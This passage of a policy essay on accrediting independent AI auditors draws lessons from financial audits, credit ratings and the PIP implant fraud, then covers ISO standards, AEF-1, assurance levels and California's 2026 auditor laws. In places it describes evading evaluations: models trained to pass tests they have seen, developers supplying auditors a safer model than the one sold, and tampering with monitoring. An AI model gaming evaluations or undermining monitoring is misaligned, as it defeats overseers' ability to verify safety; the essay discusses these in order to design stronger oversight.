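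The company then has to ask the outgoing auditor for a letter. According to SEC (2008) guidance, the auditor says in the letter whether it agrees with the company's stated reasons for the change. The company files the letter publicly and must also disclose any refusal to write one. It has to repeat the disclosure for at least two years in the papers it sends shareholders before annual meetings.

Suppose a finance director dismisses an auditor for questioning the year's profits. Within days, investors can read that the company and the auditor disagreed about profits, and they can soon read in the auditor's letter whether the company described the dispute fairly. The next auditor reads the same filing and knows where to look first. Lenders and journalists may start asking about a problem that the director hoped would go away. The disclosure rule also helps the auditor before any dismissal,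 because both sides know during the argument that a letter would follow.

But the letter helps only if the auditor was willing to disagree with the client. An auditor who gave in to keep the client has no unresolved disagreement to disclose. The rule also doesn't address companies that avoid strict auditors from the start, since they have no change of auditor to report.

There is some evidence that reporting problems can hurt an auditor's business. *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) found that audit offices that gave more adverse opinions on internal controls grew more slowly. The study focused on clients that had not received such an opinion themselves. An earlier version used 13 years of data on 885 local offices of US audit firms. According to Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*, that version found that an office's average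 fees grew by about 8% less in the year after it reported a material weakness than they would have otherwise.

That loss came on top of the fees auditors lost when clients they had criticised left. Accounting Today reported that the researchers often found such departures. PubKGroup's *Companies appear to avoid hiring auditors with a history of critical audits*, however, describes dismissals over a material weakness as less apparent than other companies' reluctance to hire the auditor. Neither pattern proves retaliation, because an office that reports many weaknesses may also charge more or have more troubled clients, and nobody assigned these auditors at random.

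An audit firm can also appease a client by reassigning the partner who gave it an adverse opinion. Because the client keeps the same firm, it has no change of auditor to disclose. *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) found that partners who had given any client an adverse opinion on its internal controls were significantly more likely to be on different assignments the next year. Their new clients tended to pay lower fees and be less prestigious. According to Thomson Reuters' *Study finds negative impact on audit partners*, the consequences were greatest when the opinion depended more on judgement and the client was more important to the firm. The researchers did not think poor auditing by these partners was a likely explanation.

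### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the issuer is to repay. The issuer usually chooses and pays the agency, and it wants a high grade so that it can borrow cheaply. The largest agencies have official status in the United States as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", and financial regulations relied on their grades for decades. Issuers therefore had a strong reason to buy ratings, even though this official role gave investors little assurance that the grades were right. A 2006 law on the agencies' registration barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

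The agencies then gave top grades to huge numbers of securities built from risky mortgages. Congress's commission on the 2008 financial crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Bad models and a shared belief that house prices would keep rising could explain much of this without any bias towards clients.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency, where a more business-oriented team rated complex securities and a surveillance team then monitored them. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between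 the two teams predicted later downgrades, so the agency, like Andersen, had people who could see the problem.

Reforms have mostly let issuers keep choosing their credit rating agency. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment up front, which loosened the link between the fee and the rating. Like similar promises about AI evaluators' pay, the agreement left the client free to choose another firm next time. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain new securities, but the final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board.

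### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify such medical devices. A national authority designates each body as competent, a process much like accreditation. The manufacturer then chooses a notified body and pays it. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

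TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's design documents and quality-control system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, and never tested the implants or looked at PIP's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff had hidden the evidence before the visits. French health inspectors found the unapproved gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing.

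TÜV Rheinland's official status was evidence that it could judge a quality system, but PIP's system was fine on paper. The fraud was in the materials the factory bought and put into the implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A Paris appeal court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU rules adopted in 2017 now require an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

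Nothing here shows that TÜV Rheinland went easy on PIP to keep its fees. An auditor with no conflict of interest could also have missed the fraud if it had announced every visit and read only the documents it was shown. AI auditors face the same problem. A developer could give Larch a model with stronger safeguards than the one it sells, and Larch would not know unless it compared the two.

### How well these lessons transfer to AI

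Frontier AI has far fewer companies and auditors than any of these industries. In the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms worked in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three organisations can competently test a model for biological risks, and one of them has a conflict of interest, that leaves two to choose from.

But the draw probably mattered mainly because a plant could not refuse a strict auditor or replace it with a lenient one, and less because it was random. A public body, or a fund that all the developers pay into, could have the same effect by choosing among two or three evaluators. The assignment might also have to last longer than in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a complicated client's business, as it surely would with an AI developer.

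Reputation might restrain auditors more in a small market, where people know each other and an auditor caught hiding something would have trouble finding other work. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives better incentives in concentrated markets, but say recent US history shows it is not enough without regulatory oversight. The US markets for auditing and credit ratings were both concentrated, since Andersen had only four comparable rivals and three agencies dominated ratings.

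AI testing has no settled way to measure the truth, which is a more serious obstacle. The colleges in Gujarat could sample the same pollutants at the same outlet as the auditors, with the same equipment and procedure. But two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree because one is better at drawing out dangerous answers. Suppose Larch finds that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and a second team cannot reproduce the result. Under a bonus formula like Gujarat's, Larch would look inaccurate and lose money for doing better work. Auditors would soon learn to report whatever they expected the second team to find.

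A second team could still check much of Larch's work by re-running its tests, confirming from the records that Larch carried them out, and seeing whether the report left out any bad results. These checks would catch invented test results, like the readings nobody took that seem to have been common in Gujarat, but not a danger that neither team knew how to look for.

Deliberate deception by the developer is even harder to rule out. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor could exclude significant deception by the company only at the highest. They say that the top two levels are not yet feasible. AI auditors will therefore have to rely heavily on judgement for some time. In the study of audit partners, the penalties for bad news were greatest where the opinion was most subjective.

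AI products also change quickly. A textile plant is much the same ten days after an audit, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. If a re-check contradicts Larch's findings after the developer has updated the model, nobody can tell whether Larch was wrong or the update changed the result. Re-checks would require the developer to keep an exact copy of the version Larch tested and of its safeguards.

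The rule on disclosing a change of auditor would be easier to adopt for AI, because it doesn't require many auditors or an agreed measure of the truth. Its definition of a disagreement already includes disputes over scope, so it would cover an argument about whether Larch could test a model without its safeguards.

It would need a different trigger, though. A listed company must always have an auditor, so a departure is easy to notice, but an AI developer can drop Larch between models without dismissing anyone. A useful rule would require the developer to report when an evaluator of its last model is not testing the new one, and let the evaluator say publicly whether the two had disagreed. The evaluator's confidentiality terms would have to allow that statement.

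## What an auditor should have to show to be accredited

Gujarat's environmental auditors had the right degrees and certificates, but many still filed false readings. Arthur Andersen's accountants were licensed, but the firm still approved Enron's misstated accounts. An accreditor for AI auditors therefore needs to check how applicants work and who can put pressure on them, as well as their qualifications.

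Exactly what an auditor should have to show is still an open question. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field that found auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections. The European Union's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An accreditor would need evidence of at least technical competence, audit competence, independence, security, capacity, sound methods and a way to handle complaints, but each additional requirement shrinks the already small pool of auditors.

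### Auditing a management system and testing a model

Accreditors in other fields mostly work from the ISO/IEC 17000 series, a family of international standards for bodies that inspect, test and certify.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which a company controls some part of its work. A certification body must show that its auditors know the subject. Someone who took no part in the audit must decide whether to grant the certificate, and the body must return to the client at least once a year. The body may not sell advice on management systems, and an auditor who has advised a client normally can't audit that client for two years. The standard allows clients to pay the body that certifies them, though it describes this as a threat to impartiality.

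ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds to those rules for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It specifies what their auditors must know about AI.

Suppose a body of this kind audits a developer whose model gives real help with making a biological weapon. The auditors read the risk policy, sample the records and interview staff. They find that the company assesses biological risk before each release, has put someone in charge of the assessments and corrects the mistakes it notices. The developer may well get its certificate, even though its biology tests are too easy and nobody has noticed that the model is dangerous. Larch might find the danger within days, but its tests would not check whether managers follow their own rules for approving a release.

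ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, is closer to Larch's work. A laboratory must show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty in its results, keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test, and compare its results with other laboratories' where it can. Most of this makes sense for AI. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input to a model can produce different outputs, so running a test once can't verify a system. Larch would have to repeat its tests and report how much the answers varied.

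But a laboratory that measures lead in water can check its instruments against a sample with a known amount of lead, and Larch has no ready-made equivalent.

ISO/IEC 17029 covers bodies that check whether a claim is true or plausible, which is what many people want an AI auditor to do. But it is a general framework that leaves detailed competence requirements to a scheme for each field.

An accreditor could borrow from all of these, but little existing material combines them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) finds that few resources for evaluating AI address both how a company builds and deploys a system and what the system does.

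### Technical competence

A list of degrees and publications is the easiest evidence to collect, and is roughly what Gujarat relied on. Published evaluations are better evidence because other experts can judge them. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated testing by third parties, is another reference point. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. But much dangerous-capability testing also depends on people probing a model by hand, which is harder to write down as a procedure.

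The best evidence would probably come from a blind test. The accreditor trains a model to have a hidden weakness, gives the same model to every applicant, and sees who finds the weakness and who reports weaknesses that aren't there. The accreditor knows the right answer, so a skilled team would not look inaccurate just because a weaker team failed to reproduce its result.

Applicants could still game the test by having their best people take it and their juniors do the paid work. They could also share answers, so the accreditor would need a new model for each round. And the test covers only weaknesses the accreditor thought to plant. It would be expensive to run for a handful of applicants, and many of the people able to design it probably work for the applicants. The accreditor could ask a government institute to build the models, provided the institute's staff don't help applicants prepare.

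### Audit competence

A good tester may be a poor auditor, because auditing requires other skills. One is reading documents carefully, which is how METR spotted the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey. An auditor also has to decide what to sample, notice when an interview contradicts a record, and avoid concluding more than the evidence supports.

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways for an auditor to be right about what it examined and wrong about the company:

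- It examines the flagship product, while a riskier version is in use inside the company.
- It tests a model with one set of filters and tools, and the company later changes them.
- It finds each component safe, but the components are dangerous in combination.
- It checks the security of the public product, while thieves could get at the model weights through poorly protected internal systems.

To test for this kind of skill, an accreditor could give applicants the files of an invented company with a few problems hidden in them. For example, the release log might name a different model version from the one in the safety tests. The accreditor could also sit in on a real audit or read the working papers from an old one. Applicants who choose which papers to submit will choose their best, so the accreditor should pick from a list of all their recent jobs. Reviewing past papers may be impossible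 at first, because evaluators under confidentiality terms like OpenAI's may not be free to show them to anyone. Future contracts would need an exception for accreditors.

If every applicant had to pass such a test, some excellent testing groups would fail, and large accounting firms that don't understand AI might do well. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialists work as subcontractors under a lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the whole audit. The accreditor can then require auditing skill from the lead and technical skill from whoever does the tests. The lead still needs to know enough about biology to notice when a specialist's conclusion doesn't follow from the results.

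### Independence: shares, income and former employers

Many experts on frontier AI used to work for a developer and still own part of it. Brundage and colleagues worry that barring them all would leave too few qualified auditors. They recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit and disclose any indirect conflicts. Under their proposal, other people on the audit may hold equity but should disclose it.

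Indirect holdings are harder to deal with. An auditor may own a fund that tracks the stock market and holds shares in a developer or in a company that has invested in one. The paper suggests adapting rules from financial auditing for such cases. It also notes that former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

The equity rule has at least two weak points. An auditor with shares in one developer has a reason to be harsh on that developer's competitors, and a ban on shares "in the company under audit" doesn't cover this. A shareholder can also do the real work as a subcontractor while somebody else is lead auditor in name only. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the second problem but say it could arise under any rule. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

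The main rule for the organisation as a whole is that it should not depend on any single client for a material share of its revenue. A share is material if people could reasonably think it threatens the auditor's independence. Rules in other fields typically set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven clients to keep each under 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an auditor that works only for them could hardly comply. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, and point out that an auditor can also lower each client's share by serving other AI companies or doing other work.

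But if that other work is advice to the same developers, the percentages may improve while the auditor becomes less independent. The paper therefore recommends strict boundaries between audits and consulting. It also recommends public registers of auditors' interests, disclosure of financial or advisory ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. It does not specify their length. If a long period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical part of the audit without leading it. Auditors should explain and prominently disclose any such exception.

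Some interests should disqualify a person from an audit, even if they are disclosed. Disclosure is easy and excludes nobody, and it lets readers discount a report they have reason to distrust. But it doesn't make the report any better, and in a small field nearly every report might carry a similar warning. A rule that requires auditors to disclose all their interests should also say what follows from those disclosures.

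None of these rules removes the incentive to win repeat work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats the separation of payer and evaluator as central to financial independence, and Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. There was little sign of that progress by September, when the Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. That overlooks the government institutes but fairly describes most of the market.

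### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The nearest thing to an existing set of criteria is AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum is a network of third-party evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, groups its own practices under five conditions.

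**Sufficient access and resources.** SecureBio tests models in a form as close as possible to the one the developer will release. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and states in its public report if its access was inadequate. This is an honest way to handle limited access, but a developer can still refuse to provide the version without safeguards.

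An auditor should have to show that it has few conflicts of interest. SecureBio, for example, never accepts money that depends on the results and doesn't let developers control its work. It asks some companies to cover its costs, does other jobs for free, and discloses which arrangement applied.

**Analytic autonomy** means that the evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its report. Brundage and colleagues include deciding what to measure, how to draw out the behaviour being tested, and what counts as success or failure. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so they can point out confidential business information.

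An auditor should be transparent about its methods and results. Readers should learn which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, on which version of the model and for how long. If its time or access was too limited, SecureBio explains how that probably affected its judgement.

SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and details that could help someone cause harm. Developers may not remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

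Most of these conditions apply to a particular job, so an evaluator could meet them on one job and then sign a contract for the next that breaks them. For instance, OpenAI's legal right to block METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's version of analytic autonomy, even though METR says the right changed nothing. An accreditor that used AEF-1 would therefore have to read the evaluator's contracts as well as inspect the organisation.

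The conflict-of-interest rules have drawn the most criticism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. It is also lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and it lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To show how the gaps combine, Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity, and gets a job offer from the developer during the evaluation.

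An accreditor could close several of these gaps with a fuller declaration form and a cooling-off period. A ban on evaluators controlled by any frontier developer would also be easy to write. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) already includes one for evaluators who work inside companies, and says they should have no other significant business with frontier developers. A rule about friends and former colleagues would be harder to write, because in a field of a few hundred people almost everyone has some at a developer. A sensible rule might cover partners, close relatives and anyone who shares the auditor's finances.

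Bak-Coleman also says that AEF-1 cannot deal with the hope of future access, a limit it shares with accreditation in general.

### Security, capacity, methods and complaints

Developers will not share much with an auditor they think will leak. To show that it can protect their information, an applicant can offer an information-security certificate, penetration test results, and records of staff vetting. The accreditor has to check the certificate's scope, because a certificate shows little if it covers the payroll system but not the laptops on which people test models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists further precautions, including activity logs, limits on each session, and rules for storing and deleting notes.

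A small group may not be able to afford all this. It could work on the developer's machines, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that giving the developer too much control over an evaluator's access or notes could undermine the evaluator's independence. Brundage and colleagues favour secure environments that protect the developer's secrets and prevent the developer from observing the auditor's work. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, an accreditor could approve an auditor to work in a particular secure facility without requiring the auditor to own one.

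Capacity means having enough people, time and computing power to do the job. A list of staff is weak evidence, because three applicants could all list the same virologist. The accreditor should ask how many hours each person has promised and who would take over if they fell ill. It makes more sense to match the required capacity to the job than to set a minimum headcount, which would be simple to enforce but would exclude small specialist groups and favour large firms with idle staff. Larch could then take on one biological test at a time, but not a year-long review of a whole company.

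Capacity also includes money to cover legal claims. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors, who have far less capital than developers, will refuse to examine the riskiest systems if doing so could expose them to huge claims. Requiring every auditor to carry very large insurance policies might have the same effect.

Published methods let outsiders judge an auditor's work, but a developer can train its model to pass tests it has seen. In biology, the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous. SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the tasks that others have seen. It also puts distinctive strings of text into its tests so it can tell whether the tests have leaked. An accreditor could require a public description of the procedure and inspect the questions in private.

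An applicant might publish an impressive procedure and not follow it. As one safeguard, the accreditor could require auditors to record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, and then compare this plan with the final report. The plan should leave room for testers to pursue alarming findings they did not expect.

A complaints process protects developers from bad audits and lets other people report weak ones. The ISO/IEC standards require someone who was not involved in the disputed work to decide or review the outcome. An applicant can show its written procedure, a log of past complaints and the corrections it has published. An empty log may mean the work was good, or that nobody knew how to complain. Developers could also use complaints to delay a report they dislike, so there should be a deadline. Brundage and colleagues want developers to be able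 to correct errors and add context at set points, with their objections on record. For a group of ten, the hardest part may be finding a colleague who wasn't involved, so several small auditors could share an outside panel.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that AI evaluation is already concentrated in well-resourced places and that evaluators from the Global South are consistently underrepresented. If accreditation requires expensive paperwork up front, it will probably make this worse.

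### Whether to accredit by level of assurance

A three-week test and a two-year inspection require different skills. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means the audit's conclusion is better supported, but that conclusion can still be that the company's safety is very poor.

| Level | Evidence and duration | What it can miss | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
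| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months testing one system through an interface, plus a few internal documents; relies heavily on the company's word | Dangers that take great skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | One evaluator or small team, with standard disclosure of conflicts |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of testing, partial access to internals, interviews and extensive documents; relies mainly on direct evidence | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | Accredited auditors with cooling-off periods, varied revenue and disclosed terms |
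| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and the authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware, logs and staff, with short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Accredited lead auditors, probably with government involvement and security clearances |

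At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might confirm that it reproduced the developer's own tests and that the developer followed its release rule. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its guess in January 2026 was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Either level could cost several million dollars a year.

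There is a good case for tying accreditation to these levels. If Larch has shown only that it can test a model through an interface, its accreditation should not let it vouch for a whole company. The independence rules also get stricter with each level, so a single standard would be too strict for short tests or too loose for long inspections.

A separate accreditation for each combination of assurance level and speciality would be unmanageable, though. Four levels and six specialities would make 24 categories, and nobody would qualify in most of them. For the top two levels, an accreditor would also have no completed work to judge applicants by. Brundage and colleagues recommend tiers and specialities for accreditation but do not say that the tiers should match the assurance levels.

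A simpler scheme would accredit an auditor for named specialities, set the highest level at which it may work, and approve lead auditors separately. It could start with AAL-1 and AAL-2. The paper does not require accreditation for AAL-1, the level of the early pilots, but a light version would still be useful there. It would let newcomers build up a record that counts towards AAL-2, when they might otherwise need accreditation to get the required experience.

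An auditor may not reach the level it is qualified for in every report. Larch may be fully qualified for AAL-2, but if the developer gives it two weeks and no documents, it can deliver only AAL-1. Its report should state the level the audit reached, and the accreditor should treat overstating that level as a serious breach.

### Accrediting people or organisations

Groves and colleagues distinguish certifying individuals from accrediting organisations in their 2025 study of professionalisation for the Ada Lovelace Institute. A person can pass an examination in biosecurity or audit methods and take that skill to their next employer, but only an organisation can have a funding policy, a secure network or a complaints process.

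Personal certificates suit a young field in which people change jobs often and many organisations are new. A few certified people could set up an auditing organisation without waiting years for it to build a reputation. ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people, requires those bodies to examine candidates fairly and to check periodically that certificate holders are still competent. In AI the checks would have to be frequent, since methods for drawing out a model's abilities can go out of date within months. It is also easier to cram for an examination than for a real audit.

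An employer can overrule a certified employee, as Andersen did with Carl Bass. Lead auditors who must sign their findings have more reason to be careful, but they also have more to lose when a client is angry, as did the accounting partners who gave adverse opinions. An accreditor should therefore ask organisations who can change a lead auditor's conclusion and whether they record such changes.

Brundage and colleagues propose a programme that would certify both individuals and organisations. Individuals would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations would qualify partly through their certified staff and partly through their quality controls. People without certificates could still do limited technical work on an audit. Brundage and colleagues especially want to recruit academics,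 including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. Recruiting them is probably the quickest way to enlarge the pool of auditors, though a student who hopes to work for a developer after graduating has a conflict of interest too.

### A ten-person applicant

Imagine a nonprofit called Rowan that tests models for biological risks. It has ten staff and an annual income of $2.5 million. One foundation gives it $2 million, developer A pays $300,000 and developer B pays $200,000. Its head of testing and one of its analysts hold shares in A from earlier jobs there. Rowan applies for accreditation to work at AAL-2.

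| Requirement | Does Rowan meet it? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Yes: it finds the planted weakness in the blind test | Take the test again at renewal |
| Audit competence | No: it has never reviewed a company's records or interviewed its managers | Work under an experienced lead auditor, or hire one |
| Independence: shares | Not for audits of A that either shareholder leads | Sell the shares, or choose another lead and disclose them |
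| Independence: income | Doubtful | Seek longer grants and more sources of income |
| Security | Partly: it has good habits but no secure facility | Use an approved outside facility |
| Capacity | Yes, for one job at a time | Agree a limit on its workload |
| Methods | Yes: it publishes its procedures and keeps its questions private | Let the accreditor inspect the questions |
| Complaints | No: all ten staff work on every project | Join a shared outside panel |

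Under the rule that Brundage and colleagues propose, the analyst can disclose the shares and keep working on A's models. The head of testing cannot lead those audits without selling their shares, and if A is a private company there may be no buyer. Rowan could do the tests for an outside lead auditor, but if the head of testing still makes all the important judgements, the outsider leads in name only. It is safer to keep the head of testing away from A altogether and accept that the work will be slower. The accreditor should also ask about audits of B, since a damaging report on B might raise the value of shares in A.

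Whether Rowan relies too heavily on A depends on the limit and on which income is counted. A's payments are 12% of Rowan's total income, which is under a 15% limit but over a 10% one. However, the benchmarks in other fields refer to fees, which exclude donations, and A pays 60% of Rowan's fees, far above either limit. Total income seems the better measure for a nonprofit because it shows whether Rowan could survive without A, which it could as long as the foundation keeps paying.

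The foundation provides 80% of Rowan's money, and a rule about clients doesn't cover it. If the foundation's wealth comes from shares in a developer, that may be a larger conflict for Rowan than A's payments. To cut the foundation's share to half without losing the grant, Rowan would have to raise its other income from $500,000 to $2 million. Developers are the obvious source, so a strict limit on donors could make Rowan more dependent on the companies it audits. A grant that the foundation commits for several years, with no say over what Rowan tests, would protect Rowan more than a quick search for new clients.

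A reasonable accreditor could approve Rowan now as a specialist subcontractor for biological testing at AAL-2, and reconsider it as a lead auditor once it has hired someone with audit experience. The accreditor should make approval conditional on the foundation disclosing its stakes in AI companies. If the foundation refuses, Rowan will have to find other funding or go without accreditation.

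## Who grants the status: registers, licences and private bodies

Rowan cannot become an accredited auditor until somebody has the authority to accredit it, and in the United States that authority is only beginning to develop. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the status of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026) contain the final texts. AB 1405 sets up a public register. SB 813 creates a more demanding status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors who can show that they know how to assess the risks of AI.

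Two bills would go further. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would have a state office accredit the firms that check frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit of large developers, and would also require the largest of them to hire a federally licensed IVO.

| Scheme | Who decides | Does anyone test competence? | Who chooses the auditor | Grounds for removal | Start |
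|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, register (California law) | Government Operations Agency | No, though auditors must assign competent staff | The client | Any violation of the law, after notice and a chance to put it right | January 1, 2029 |
| SB 813, IVO status (California law) | Government Operations Agency | Yes, through an application | The client, who need not hire an IVO at all | The agency will write the procedure; it must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, security lapses and other failings | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
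| S. 10373 (New York bill) | A state office | Yes, once accreditation begins | The developer; from 2029, only among accredited verifiers | The office would set them | Accreditation compulsory from January 1, 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (federal bill) | Nobody | No, though the auditor must have "demonstrated competence" | The developer | None, since the auditor has no status to lose | One year after enactment |
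| FRONTIER Act, IVO licence (federal bill) | An under secretary of commerce | Yes, through a detailed plan | The developer, among licensed IVOs | Six findings that make revocation compulsory | One year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence |

In all five schemes in the table, the company under audit, or whoever else is paying, picks the auditor. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, the plants could not choose their auditors.

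### California's register

Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without being on the register. This works like a licensing law, except that the Government Operations Agency will not examine auditors before adding them. To register, Larch would send its name and contact details, a list of the California laws under which it audits, any accreditations it holds and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It would also send its standard operating procedure, with trade secrets blacked out, and pay a yearly fee. It would not have to name its owners, clients or funders.

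The agency's website must carry a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state, but Larch must display its registration number on all its advertising. A customer who sees the number in an advertisement and never visits the website could easily mistake it for state approval.

The law does regulate how registered auditors behave. They must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. They may not audit their own work, or take an audit if an interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. Each report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access. If a developer refused to give Larch a version of the model without safeguards, Larch would have to say so in its report. But the law requires Larch to give the report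 only to the developer.

Enforcement under AB 1405 is weak because it relies largely on complaints. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, including the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general, but it does not have to inspect auditors or re-check their work. The client who has the report is the person least likely to complain if the audit was too lenient.

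It is also unclear how much of Larch's work the law covers. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If a developer asks Larch, out of caution, to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, the test may fall outside that definition. But California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework commits it to biological testing, a review of whether it kept that commitment looks like a covered audit, and the test itself might be one too. Read literally, the ban could even apply to a company's in-house auditors, since it covers any "person" who conducts a covered audit. The agency can adopt regulations and will probably need them to settle such questions.

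Licensed accountants and accounting firms must still register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and the contents of reports if they follow their profession's statute, code of conduct and attestation standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the state accountancy board, which investigates under its own procedures.

This exemption spares accounting firms a second set of rules on matters their profession has regulated for decades, but it also frees them from the duty to assign people with the specialised expertise an audit needs. The accountants' code requires professional competence, so a firm that knows nothing about biology should turn down a biological audit. If it accepts, the accountancy board will have to judge whether its tests of an AI model were adequate.

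Lawmakers also weakened the rules on changing jobs. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars an individual from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there only while taking part in the audit. Larch's lead tester could therefore apply to the developer as soon as their work on the audit ends.

A 12-month rule still applies in the other direction. Larch may not assign someone to an audit if, during the previous year, that person worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. This is useful because people are poor judges of work they recently did. But a tester who hopes for a job offer from the developer has a more direct reason to soften an adverse finding than one who has already left. The best argument for the change is that some testers might avoid audit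 work altogether if they had to give up a year of job offers, since developers are among the main employers of people with these skills.

The drafts would have opened the register in January 2027, two years earlier than the final law.

### California's independent verification organisations

SB 813 was very different in its first version, which would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That presumption would have made certificates very valuable to developers, who would have had reason to choose certifiers known for granting them easily.

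By the summer of 2026, the bill proposed a seven-member commission, including representatives of AI businesses, academia, civil society and workers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed that version in July. The commission would have published a minimum standard for checking that a system complied with state law and an advanced standard based on emerging best practice. Fathom sponsored the bill, and several technology trade associations opposed it.

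The enacted law has no commission and no presumption of reasonable care. A court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant evidence, but the audit does not decide the case. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its application requirements, its criteria and its procedures for suspending or ending IVO status. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

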